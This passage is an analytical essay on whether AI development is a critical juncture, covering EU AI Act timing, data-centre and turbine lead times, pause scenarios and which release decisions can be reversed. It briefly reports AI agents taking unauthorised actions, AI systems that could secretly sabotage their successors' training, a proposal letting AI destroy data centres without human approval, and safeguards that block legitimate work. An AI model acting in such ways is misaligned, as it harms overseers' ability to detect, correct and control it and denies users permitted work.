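Narayanan and Kapoor's warning relies on people being able to build good institutions more easily now than later, and Norway's experience with oil suggests the same. Historical institutionalists, political scientists who study how institutions persist and change over long periods, have tried to work out when such early choices matter most. They use "institutions" to mean organisations, laws, public policies and whole political regimes. Many of them see history as long stretches in which an institution barely changes, separated by short periods in which people can remake it. They call these periods critical junctures.

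### A short period in which choices matter more

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect a particular outcome than before or afterwards. Economic, cultural and organisational constraints loosen, so powerful people have more options than usual. Their choice then starts a path-dependent process, in which each step makes it harder to go back, and their options narrow again.

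A critical juncture has to be short compared with how long its consequences last. A decade could be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one a year later.

One of their examples is January 1933, the month Hitler became chancellor of Germany. The historian Henry Ashby Turner argued that by then Germany could no longer return to full democracy, but could still have become a military dictatorship instead of a Nazi one. The army had the power to keep order, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and his party was losing votes. About a dozen people decided the outcome, and Turner concluded from the documents that they were free to decide as they liked.

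Capoccia and Kelemen don't count a tipping point as a critical juncture. When pressure builds up over a long time, they argue, the chance of the outcome rises steadily, and no short period gives people unusual influence over it. Somebody might still prevent the change just before the threshold, but they could also have prevented it years earlier. A tipping point is therefore a deadline for using an opportunity that already existed, whereas a critical juncture creates a new one. The voters in the invented country, who could halve the use of AI until year 4, faced a deadline.

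They also doubt that politics works like Arthur's models of competing technologies, in which many small choices settle the result. Arthur imagined an island where drivers gradually settle on one side of the road, but an official rule made Parisians keep right from 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the rule to much of Europe. Some people's choices matter far more than others', and an analyst who treats a juncture as a series of random events will overlook those choices.

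### Junctures that end without change

A critical juncture can end with the old institution still in place. The period is critical because people could have chosen differently, so Capoccia and Kelemen include what they call near misses, in which people seriously considered a change and then rejected it. In earlier work, Capoccia studied European democracies between the world wars where leaders' decisions helped democracy survive. A historian who looked only at the democracies that collapsed could not tell which decisions helped the others survive.

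The same would be true of a year in which governments nearly limited the training of AI models but decided against it. The law would not have changed, yet that year might have mattered more than one in which they passed several minor acts.

A critical juncture may also produce a result that nobody wanted. *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia's later survey of the field, describes Stathis Kalyvas's study of the Catholic parties of late nineteenth-century Western Europe. Both the Church and conservative politicians opposed founding such parties, but their moves against anticlerical liberals produced them anyway, and the parties played a large part in twentieth-century politics. In France, conditions looked equally suitable, but no such party appeared. People at a critical juncture can therefore greatly influence the outcome without being able to control it.

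### How critical was it?

Historians often disagree about which of two moments mattered more. Capoccia and Kelemen offer two measures to make such disagreements clearer. The *probability jump* is how far the chance of an outcome rises from its lowest point just before or during the juncture, with extra weight if the outcome ends up nearly certain. The *temporal leverage* is how long the consequences last compared with the juncture itself. They combine the two in one score:

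score = (P₁ − P₀) ÷ (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ ÷ T₀)

P₀ is the lowest chance of the outcome, and P₁ is its chance after the juncture. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end until the outcome. The natural logarithm, ln, keeps very old events from scoring highly just because they are old. If T₀ is longer than T₁, the score is negative, and the period was not a critical juncture for that outcome.

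Capoccia and Kelemen compare a decision that raises the chance of an outcome from 10% to 60% years in advance with one that raises it from 90% to 95% a few hours in advance. If the first took a month and came five years before the outcome, and the second took an hour and came ten hours before it, the first scores about 1.4 and the second about 0.1, even though the second was the last decision before the outcome.

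They don't want historians to calculate such scores for real cases, because nobody can put precise probabilities on the past. The formula helps show what two rival accounts disagree about. They use it for this purpose when comparing two moments in the growth of the European Union's legal system.

The first moment was the drafting of Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which lets national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official suggested the article, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. National judges found that the European court could be an ally in domestic disputes, and people brought cases hoping to change national policy. The court used these cases to extend its authority. The second moment came in 1963 and 1964, when the court ruled that individuals could rely on European law in national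 courts and that European law overrides conflicting national law.

Capoccia and Kelemen consider Article 177 a critical juncture but doubt that the court's 1963 and 1964 rulings were one, although the legal system could not have developed without them. The court wanted more authority and had plenty of cases, so it might well have made the rulings later if it had not made them then. National judges and governments also accepted the rulings only gradually, in a process that lasted until 1979.

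A long legacy is not enough to make a decision a critical juncture. Jedlička cites Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 as a single political decision that steered a whole industry, because it settled a conflict between railways that used different track widths. British trains still use the winning width, but most of the country's track already had it by 1846, so the Act may have made little difference. If the Act raised the chance of that result from 90% to 98%, it would score only about a tenth as much as if it had raised the chance from 20% to 98%.

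### Why some choices last

A juncture has a long legacy only if something keeps the choice in place. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Paul Pierson argues that the increasing returns economists study in technology are probably common in politics too. *Positive Feedback in the Political* (2008), a post by the Sunlight Foundation, a US open-government group, quotes his four reasons. Political action usually needs many people to join in, so a cause that already has supporters attracts more. Politics consists largely of institutions, and people make plans around their rules. Those who hold authority can use it to gain more power over their rivals. Politics is also complicated and opaque, so it is hard to see that a policy is failing, or why.

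Suppose a government puts a new licensing office for AI inside its trade ministry. Companies hire staff who know how the office works, and officials make careers there. Companies that got licences early have a reason to defend the rules against newcomers. Ten years later, moving the office to a safety regulator would upset all of them, even if everyone agreed the trade ministry had been the wrong place for it.

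This only works if people expect the rules to last. Capoccia's survey describes research by Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo on countries where governments often overturn or ignore their own laws. People there don't invest much in any set of rules, so the rules stay easy to replace. A struggle over such rules settles little, because another one soon follows. Some AI governance has the same weakness. Schiff (2026) writes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that the United States and Britain criticised the commitments made at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and he takes this as a sign that voluntary coordination between countries is brittle.

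### What was there before

Political scientists also disagree about how much of the outcome people decide during the juncture. Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, separates permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which make countries or institutions develop differently while the constraints are loose. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons look at critical antecedents, which are differences that existed before the juncture and combined with people's choices to produce the result.

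The Black Death shows how permissive conditions, productive conditions and critical antecedents fit together. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) retells the account by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in *Why Nations Fail*. The plague killed 30 to 50% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and wages rose because workers were scarce. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger there. In Western Europe, workers gained power and feudalism weakened. The shortage of workers was a permissive condition, and the lords' response was a productive one. If the eastern lords could hold wages down only because they were already more powerful, that earlier difference was a critical antecedent.

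Acemoglu and Robinson define a critical juncture as a major event that disrupts the balance of power in a society. They argue that it magnifies small differences between countries and sends them along separate paths. This can happen without anyone having an unusually free choice. An eastern European lord who capped wages may have done only what any lord in his position would have done. By contrast, Turner thought a few people could easily have decided otherwise in January 1933.

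"AI is a critical juncture" can therefore mean either that people have a rare chance to choose, or that AI will widen existing differences. Only the first claim implies a decisive choice. Evidence for the second may count against the first, because the more an outcome depends on earlier differences, the less people can change it by choosing.

Capoccia uses Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote, to argue that choices matter. People had demanded parliamentary reform since the middle of the eighteenth century, and the demand rose and fell with the economy without producing a reform. In Thomas Ertman's account, the Act came when it did because of decisions by a small number of politicians, above all Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. Earlier conditions explain why reform was possible, but not why it happened in 1832, because they had made it possible long before then.

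### Transformation by small steps

Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney reject the assumption that institutions stay much the same between junctures. They see an institution as a place where groups compete for power and keep trying to bend the rules their way. Through *layering*, people add new rules to old ones until the additions matter more than the original. Through *conversion*, they reinterpret existing rules to serve a different purpose. After enough small steps, an institution may do something quite different from what its founders intended, without ever going through a crisis.

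Capoccia acknowledges that if an institution develops that way, there is little reason to study its founding in detail. He thinks both patterns occur, and that Streeck and Thelen accept this too, but that nobody has worked out well enough when to expect each.

If the gradual view is right, an early mistake in AI law need not be permanent, because people may be able to correct it without reopening the whole law. But getting the founding right may not be enough either. A safety agency with an excellent mandate could become an industry-promotion agency through fifteen years of budget decisions and new guidelines, none of which anybody would remember as the turning point.

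### Writers who apply the idea to AI

In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) applied historical institutionalism to AI early on. She argued that the first public bodies to govern AI would be especially important because they would shape how governments saw later AI systems. Once a body exists, it is hard to change its mandate or procedures. A decision not to create one can also limit what governments do later. She added that when something unexpected happens, governments often use existing bodies and texts because that is quicker than developing new ones.

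Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, draws a similar lesson from Acemoglu and Robinson. He suggests that early decisions about regulation and about how companies design and use AI may have lasting effects on who benefits and who bears the risks. Both papers base this expectation on how other institutions have developed, and neither traces the long-term effects of a past AI decision.

Nagar and Eaves, who write that there has been little work on AI as a critical juncture, give the fullest argument of the three. They expect AI to make countries' institutions diverge for four reasons:

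1. AI affects many sectors in different ways, and each country will adapt the sectors it cares about most.
2. AI changes faster than law, so the laws a country already has will shape its response.
3. Access is very unequal. The United States and China hold over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people do not use the internet.
4. Governments disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI because it saw an economic opportunity, whereas Britain set up an institute to test AI systems because it feared serious harm.

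The second reason has the best evidence. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of how American social media platforms handled deepfakes (fabricated images or videos of real people). The platforms removed deepfakes reported as breaches of copyright but left up those reported as breaches of privacy, because the United States had specific laws for copyright but not for privacy. China passed rules on deepfakes in 2022, though it often applied them poorly. Existing law shaped the first response in both countries. The example doesn't show whether the difference between them will grow, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts it will.

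The third reason fits that theory less well. The gap between countries that can train the most advanced models and countries still extending internet access is already enormous, and explaining why their institutions differ doesn't require a critical juncture.

The fourth reason is closer to a juncture where people have a real choice. The political scientist Mark Blyth, whose work Capoccia describes, studied the economic crises of the 1930s and 1970s. He argued that the group that persuades others what kind of crisis they face also decides which institutions they build to solve it. Governments will likewise build different institutions depending on whether they see AI mainly as a threat to jobs, a weapon or an industry to win.

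Nagar and Eaves expect countries' institutions to diverge more the faster AI develops and the more concentrated it is. They expect the least divergence if AI improves slowly and spreads quickly, because governments would then have time to learn from one another. In their essay, they give reasons for this forecast but do not test it against past technologies. If they are right, slow AI development would make the juncture less extreme, but countries would still diverge.

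### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The two measures can be tried on the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 focused on high-risk uses of AI. In late 2022 generative AI, which produces text and images on request, suddenly became popular. According to Schiff, this took officials and legislators who had worked on AI for years largely by surprise. They quickly changed the draft, adding duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The law passed in 2024, and Schiff expects major changes to be harder now.

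Schiff contrasts steady progress in AI, which would let governance develop gradually, with progress marked by sudden breaks such as the release of ChatGPT in 2022. But that release mainly brought a sudden jump in AI's popularity. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT was not much more capable than models OpenAI had already made available to developers. AI can improve by small steps and still force legislators to act within months if millions of people discover it at once.

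The EU already had a draft law under discussion, the kind of existing text Stix expected governments to use. If it had adopted the Act in the summer of 2022, legislators would have had to amend a finished law instead. The timing of the draft, which had nothing to do with chatbots, was a critical antecedent.

For the first measure, the outcome is defined here as the EU still having binding rules written for the developers of general-purpose models. This example assumes that the juncture lasted 18 months, from late 2022 to the middle of 2024, and that the chance of that outcome afterwards was 70%. Critics and defenders of the law might accept these assumptions but disagree about the chance before the juncture. The scores below use two invented values for that earlier chance.

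| Chance before and after the juncture | Score if the outcome is for 2034 | Score if the outcome is for 2054 |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 70% | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| From 60% to 70% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Different estimates of the chance beforehand change the score fivefold, whereas twenty more years of legacy raise it by little more than half. Even that increase is too large, because nobody should be as confident about 2054 as about 2034. So waiting to see the legacy won't settle the argument if people disagree about what the EU would have done otherwise.

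One reason to choose the lower row is that the EU's legislators, like the European court in 1963, would have had other opportunities. Chatbots would have gone on spreading, and the Commission could have proposed a separate law a few years later. The higher row becomes more plausible if the outcome is defined more narrowly, for example as placing the duties on whoever develops a model instead of on the companies that use it, because the legislators could easily have written that part differently. Capoccia and Kelemen would look for evidence in the negotiating record, especially options that the negotiators considered and only narrowly rejected.

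The second measure, temporal leverage, has no final value yet because the law is still in force. By October 2026, about 28 months after the middle of 2024, its legacy had lasted only about one and a half times as long as the juncture. That gives a temporal leverage of 0.44, compared with about 5 for January 1933. The German figure uses the full twelve years of the Nazi regime, whereas an analyst who picks a future end date for the law's legacy is making a forecast.

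It is also too early to tell whether the rules have begun to sustain themselves in the way Pierson describes. Signs would include companies building their products around the rules and then opposing their repeal, or courts relying on the rules in other cases. The gradual view suggests also watching for changes in what the law does while its text on general-purpose models stays the same. People could make such changes because the Act allows the Commission to revise its guidelines and, as Schiff notes, contains provisions for updating the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses.

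Other countries faced the same surge in popularity, so their responses could serve as a comparison. As Capoccia and Kelemen point out, what might have happened in one country may actually have happened in another. The United States, for instance, has mostly preferred separate rules for each sector. But Capoccia and Kelemen also warn that later governments learn from earlier ones, so the cases aren't independent. Legislators elsewhere could watch the EU, and its rules influence companies and governments beyond its borders. The countries also differed before 2022, so it is hard to attribute later differences to the choices they made that year.

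### Where the theory fits AI badly

Scholars usually identify critical junctures long afterwards, and they still debate how many years must pass before anyone can be sure an event was one. The concept is imprecise even when applied to old cases. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* argues that, without a theory of causation, it is hard to know what researchers mean when they call an event a critical juncture.

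People who live through a juncture can still observe part of it. They can see whether several options are open, who has the power to choose between them and how close the decision is. Capoccia and Kelemen ask historians to take this point of view too, because anyone who only works backwards from results overlooks near misses. But people in the moment risk seeing every year as critical. Since 2022 it would have been easy to describe each new model or summit as a critical juncture for AI, but a critical juncture is a period when choices matter more than usual, so not every year can be one.

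A juncture is also critical for a particular institution. Many institutions stay the same through a period of upheaval, and an institution can face its own critical juncture in an otherwise quiet year. The months that were critical for European law may have made little difference to how companies in California trained their models. Anyone who calls the 2020s the critical juncture for AI needs to specify which institution and which outcome.

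That is harder for AI than for a party system, because the outcomes people worry about most depend on several institutions at once. Nagar and Eaves mention the Industrial Revolution, in which British fire insurers helped corporations invest in new industry, and the corporations' growth helped create the modern insurance business. Whether people keep control of AI may similarly depend on how company boards, courts, armies and regulators develop together. Each might face its critical juncture at a different time, and a good choice in one could fail because of a bad one in another.

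The most serious difference from past critical junctures is that AI keeps changing while people decide what to do about it. After the Black Death, lords and workers adjusted to a labour shortage that was much the same from one year to the next. By the time legislators' rules for the models of 2023 applied, AI had changed considerably. Path dependence normally makes a choice last because people adapt to it, but they may not have time to adapt to a choice about AI before the technology changes again.

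The rules might then survive on paper while covering less and less of what matters, which historical institutionalists call drift. Or lawmakers might reopen the question with each new ability. If the EU had to rewrite its rules every four years, after 18 months of bargaining each time, the temporal leverage of each round would be about 1. No single round would matter much, and the series would look more like the gradual change that Streeck, Thelen and Mahoney describe.

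One way to avoid these difficulties is to treat the entire takeoff as one critical juncture, perhaps five years long, with a legacy of centuries. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition allows this, since some junctures proposed by other scholars lasted as long as 23 years. But they warn that the longer a juncture lasts, the more constraints tend to return, and that a different model of change may then fit better. A juncture that long would also contain thousands of decisions, and the definition doesn't help identify which of them had lasting effects.

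## Are today's orders for chips, data centres and power already deciding the path?

Orders for power plants and chips are easy to pick out from those thousands of decisions, because the buyer signs each one on a known date and loses money by backing out. Companies place these orders years before the equipment arrives, without knowing what AI will be able to do by then. Some of the power plants they order in 2026 will start running in 2031. AI can change a lot in five years, since OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in 2021.

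### Ordering years ahead

A large AI data centre needs chips, a building and more electricity than most local grids can spare. In the United States, many developers therefore plan to build their own gas power plants beside their data centres, but turbines are among the hardest parts to get. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, wrote in 2026 that a large turbine takes more than five years to arrive, and that one ordered then would on average start running in 2031. Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months. One manufacturer puts the wait at five years, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

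In April 2025, the American manufacturer GE Vernova offered delivery in 2028 for new turbine orders, according to Energy Connects' *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers* (2025). By August 2026, it was offering 2031 (Jaffe, 2026). A customer who waited those 16 months to order would therefore get a turbine about three years later. Economists recommend waiting when people will learn something useful in the meantime, but here waiting delays delivery by years, so it makes sense for a buyer to order first and decide later what the turbine is for.

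Large transformers, which change the voltage between a power plant, the grid and a building, take two to three years to arrive after they are ordered. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect a generator to the grid. Patrick Tarver, a broker the magazine interviewed, denies that there is a shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings, and he blames utilities for dealing only with suppliers they know. He makes his living selling transformers, and the magazine found his claim hard to verify. If he is right, utilities could avoid some of the delay by using other suppliers, without new factories being built.

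A data centre that relies on the public grid may wait longer still. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that building a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Reopening a closed nuclear reactor can be quicker. In 2024 the American power company Constellation agreed to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which it had closed in 2019, and to sell the electricity to Microsoft for 20 years. It first planned the restart for 2028, but in 2025 moved the date up to 2027. Few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

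Chip factories also take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and told investors in January 2025 that volume production had begun there a few months earlier. AI chips need fast memory too, which is scarce. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) projects that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

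### How much companies are building

The same IEA report puts the largest technology companies' capital spending at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projects a further 75% rise in 2026, which would take it above $700 billion. Most of this goes on data centres. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) notes that five companies now spend more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas.

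The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, around 3% of the world's total, up from 485 in 2025. In Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, the largest AI data centre in operation is xAI's Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The projected increase would be enough to run about 56 sites of that size at full power all year.

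*The IEA Weighs in* notes that a year earlier the agency had projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Its forecast hardly changed even though spending surged, because equipment shortages limit how much companies can build by 2030. Orders placed now will have more effect after 2030, when the IEA thinks demand could exceed its central projection.

Announced plans are a poor guide to what will exist, because a company can lower a target much more easily than it can cancel a power station. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, OpenAI was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the reduction is smaller than it looks.

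### What an order settles

Ordering a power plant and a data centre fixes several things for decades. The equipment limits how much computing the site can do, and the type of power plant usually fixes the fuel. The location determines which government can inspect the site, tax it or cut off its power, and who could attack it. Data centres have already become targets in conflict zones, according to the IEA.

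The order does much less to determine how anyone will use the site. A company can train a new model on its chips one month, then use many of the same chips to answer customers' questions the next, or rent them to a competitor. A government can change the rules on what the owner may train there. So the choices that matter most for AI safety remain open after the site is built, although the amount of computing power limits how quickly people could carry out a bad one.

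In a 2000 article, the management scholar Gregory Unruh explained why such investments are hard to abandon. He coined the term "carbon lock-in" for the way industrial economies become committed to fossil fuels. Cars, for example, depend on roads, refineries, petrol stations and mechanics, and governments added transport ministries, fuel taxes and driving licences. Each of these suits the others, and the people who work in them have reasons to defend the whole arrangement, so a better engine would have to compete with all of it.

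Something similar could grow up around AI. GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output from 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 to 30 in 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026), and its new factories will need customers. Towns will come to rely on taxes from data centres. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) includes path dependence among the processes that could make AI's environmental harm last. The direct effect on the climate is modest, since the IEA expects data centres to cause about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035. Unruh's idea matters more here for politics, because a legislator who wants to limit AI in 2032 may have to argue with turbine makers, electricians and local mayors as well as AI companies.

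Take-or-pay contracts strengthen this commitment by making the buyer pay for an agreed minimum, whether or not it is used. Since 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has required large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers from paying for unused power lines. It also gives the data centre's owner a reason to keep the machines running, because switching them off saves very little.

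Companies usually write off chips over five or six years, whereas a gas plant built to power them can run for thirty or more. The owner therefore has to decide several times during the plant's life whether to buy new chips, and each purchase gives a regulator another chance to intervene. The IEA expects a server rack the size of a large refrigerator to draw as much power by 2027 as 65 households, four times as much as in 2025. A data hall designed today may therefore need rebuilding before it can house the chips of 2031.

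But a ban on new chips would take a long time to reduce the world's computing power. Suppose companies have doubled their purchases every year and each chip lasts exactly five years. In the last five years they bought 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, 31 in total. If they then stop buying, only the oldest unit retires in the first year. They still have 24 units after three years and 16 after four. The last 16 retire after five, though in practice owners who couldn't replace their chips would probably keep them running longer.

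### One order from 2026 to 2031

The order of these commitments determines how long a company can still leave cheaply. A developer who wants a 300-megawatt data centre with its own large gas turbines would pay about $900 million for the turbines at $3,000 per kilowatt, which Noble gives as the recent average price. The lead times below come from the manufacturers and surveys already described, but the costs of leaving are invented.

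| Date | Step | Cost of leaving after this step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Reserve a place in the turbine maker's queue | $20 million |
| October 2027 | Turn the reservation into a firm order | $200 million |
| March 2028 | Order the transformers, 144 weeks ahead | $250 million |
| 2029 | Start the buildings | $1 billion |
| 2030 | Order the chips | Several billion dollars |
| 2031 | Start running the site | Nearly everything, less resale value |

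The developer's last chance to withdraw cheaply is just before it places the firm order in October 2027, more than three years before the site starts operating. According to S&P Global, the German manufacturer Siemens Energy expects to turn reservations into firm orders within six to twelve months on average, so some customers would have to decide by the spring of 2027. Nobody could know by then which models the site would run, or whether the developer's main customer would still want the site.

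The developer pays for the chips, its largest expense, last, and by then it has strong reasons to go ahead. Suppose the power plant and buildings cost $3 billion, the chips cost $9 billion, and the developer expects the finished site to be worth $13 billion. In 2026 the developer would not start if a regulation reduced the site's value by slightly more than $1 billion. In 2030, with $3 billion already spent and unrecoverable, it will finish the site unless the regulation costs it more than $4 billion. A government therefore needs a much harsher rule to stop the project in 2030, even though the site is no more useful than it was in 2026.

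This gives a government two good times to act. The first is before October 2027, when a mild rule would be enough. The second is in 2030, when the developer still needs chips from one of a few suppliers, and a government with influence over those suppliers could block the sale.

### Cancellations, resales and halts

Many of the projects in today's queue will never get that far. Of GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts, only 53 are firm orders and 63 are reservations. Noble says some customers buy turbines as a precaution, and that nobody can tell from the orders how many are for data centres. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the gas plants planned for American data centres.

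Requests for power also shrink when they cost money. After AEP Ohio adopted its minimum payment, the data-centre requests in its queue fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. More than half of the original requests seem to have come from developers who were asking in several places at once or were not sure they would build.

However, one company's cancellation may make little difference to the total capacity built. In early 2025, analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped plans for about two gigawatts of data centres in the United States and Europe, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. The same holds for turbines, because the next customer in the queue will take the cancelled order's place. A single order is expensive to undo, which is one test for a decisive choice, but it fails another because it changes the outcome very little.

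A widespread loss of confidence among lenders and investors could halt many projects within months. Data-centre projects have become too expensive for technology companies to pay for out of their own funds, according to the IEA, so the pace of building depends on whether outside funders expect a return. A halt might also leave a lot of unused equipment, as happened with gas turbines after the dot-com boom, and later buyers could buy it cheaply.

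Governments can also halt projects. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. A pause blocks projects before they connect, when stopping them costs least, and leaves existing sites running. Developers can build in another state or generate their own power, although a developer who joined the turbine queue after the pause might wait until 2031. One state's pause does little to limit the world's computing power unless others follow.

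### Computing power built during a pause

AI's dependence on large, visible buildings often reassures people who want to slow it down. It partly reassures Kokotajlo too, but he thinks the buildings could also make a slowdown dangerous. He discussed this in July 2026 in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview about his group's AI 2040 scenario, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI research but keep building data centres.

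Suppose the two countries stop in 2029, a year away from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. If the agreement collapses in 2033, companies will have much more computing power than they had in 2029, and Kokotajlo thinks they might then need only a month to reach superintelligence. People would have a twelfth of the time to notice something going wrong, and the first company to finish might do so before anyone else knew it had started.

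*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates to calculate how much faster AI would improve itself with more compute. It compares the extra compute to dry wood that a city piles up inside its walls while holding back a fire. In the scenario, the world has about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and 100 times as much again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI would improve itself about five times as fast for every tenfold increase in compute. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

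These results depend heavily on the factor of five, which nobody has been able to test. If a tenfold increase in compute only doubled the speed, the year would shrink to three months by 2033 and about three weeks by 2040. Those periods would still be alarmingly short, but governments would have time to meet.

The size of the danger also depends on what would have happened without a pause. Forethought points out that if AI improving itself was almost certain to kill everyone anyway, faster self-improvement adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented AI from improving itself very fast, years of building more compute during the pause could create the danger the pause was meant to avoid.

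### Data centres built to be destroyed

If the agreement collapses, Kokotajlo wants everyone to end up roughly where they started, so he proposes that both sides be able to destroy any data centre built after the deal. He would combine two methods. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, where the rival could seize them. If the rival tried to, the owners would probably wreck their own chips to keep them out of its hands. He would rather that happened in Mongolia than have China fire missiles at data centres near Washington.

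He wants destruction to be very expensive for both sides, so that neither threatens it over a tariff. Forethought doubts that either side would go through with it. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear power from striking first. But here the same fear would deter a country from punishing a rival that broke the agreement, because it would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed the rival's.

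Forethought concludes that the threat would have to cover most of the physical economy, not just data centres, because a country that still had chip factories and billions of robots could quickly replace what it lost. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because it would fall further behind the United States. In the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but it would have only a tenth as much if both sides destroyed the new sites and went back to the older chips they had kept in storage.

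Speed is another difficulty. If AI could improve itself from human level to superintelligence in a week, an inspector who took several days to confirm a violation might be too late. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but people would give up one of the most consequential decisions in the agreement.

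Kokotajlo accepts much of this. If one side broke the agreement and the other thought the result would probably be safe, he expects it might not want to ruin its economy, and everyone would have to hope for the best. He still prefers this to the present course because people would have had several more years to study the systems and argue over whether they were safe.

### Why compute might still be governable

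Compute is also concentrated, which makes it easier to control than most technologies. Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres hold about 99% of the compute that matters for AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that governments could easily control the supply of new chips, since only a few companies can design them and a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries under their influence. Existing chips would be harder to control because smuggling has already scattered some of them. Kokotajlo worries that China could not prove it was keeping an agreement if it didn't know where all its own chips were.

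He also responds to the worry that small secret projects make regulation hopeless. If a hidden group with 1% of the world's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the companies with the rest could do it in a few months, so anyone with this worry should fear those companies even more. If progress is slow without a lot of compute, secret projects matter less and regulation is easier.

Governments could also regulate how companies use the data centres they have. Kokotajlo guesses that frontier companies now use perhaps half of their compute for research and training. He tentatively suggests requiring them to use 80% to serve customers and 20% for research, which he thinks might slow AI progress by 25 to 50%. An inspector could check this without understanding the research, and customers might pay a little less because more chips would be available to serve them.

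A limit on use is easy to introduce because owners can move chips from one job to another, but this also makes it easy to break. A company could move the 80% back to research in far less time than it takes to build a data centre. Chips added to serve customers would therefore increase the compute available for a later race, even if every company kept to the limit for years. Physically changing the chips so that they couldn't train models would help, and the interview lists kits for this among the things engineers should develop.

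Forethought's alternative, which the interview credits to the researcher Tom Davidson, is to stop building data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Forethought argues that this would be easier to reverse, because governments could later lift a ban on new hardware but would have to destroy valuable property to undo a buildup. Kokotajlo called the plan reasonable but prefers his own, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and he thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to cause trouble than more copies of a familiar kind. He also argued that plenty of compute would let developers use a safer method even if it were ten times less efficient. Forethought isn't sure which plan is safer overall.

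Long lead times favour the ban on hardware. If it collapsed, companies would have to wait years for more power and chips, and other governments could use that time to respond. The wait would be much shorter if the ban covered only chips and developers had kept building power plants and empty data centres. A ban agreed in 2029 would also have to deal with turbines that companies ordered in 2026 and 2027 and that had not yet arrived. The buyers could no longer cancel cheaply, and would expect either to install the turbines or to be paid for giving them up.

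## Which decisions to train or release an AI system can be taken back?

Once a data centre is running, its owner still has to decide which models to train there and who may use them. AI companies reversed several such decisions in 2026, one within about a minute. Other decisions about similar models cannot be reversed, because too many people would have to act.

| Act | What it takes to undo it | What remains afterwards |
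|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | The developer stops the run and can delete the model | The money spent, and anything the model did to outside systems |
| Offering a model through the company's own servers | The company switches it off | Whatever users have already obtained from it |
| Publishing a model's weights | Everybody who has a copy deletes it | Any copy that one person keeps |
| Building a model into services that others depend on | Each service finds another model or goes back to using people | The skills and staff that the services lost in the meantime |

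Developers can easily stop a training run because they save copies of the model as they go and can resume from the latest one. But they can't undo what a model has already done, even by deleting it. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

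A developer may also not know what it needs to reverse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers AI systems that work inside an AI company and could interfere with the training of their successors. It says that irreversible sabotage would generally have gone unnoticed. Switching off the first system would then do little good, because the company would still be using the sabotaged successors.

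A company that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw access to part of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company would at first give only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber functions, and would refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it.

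### How a threshold creates a yes-or-no decision

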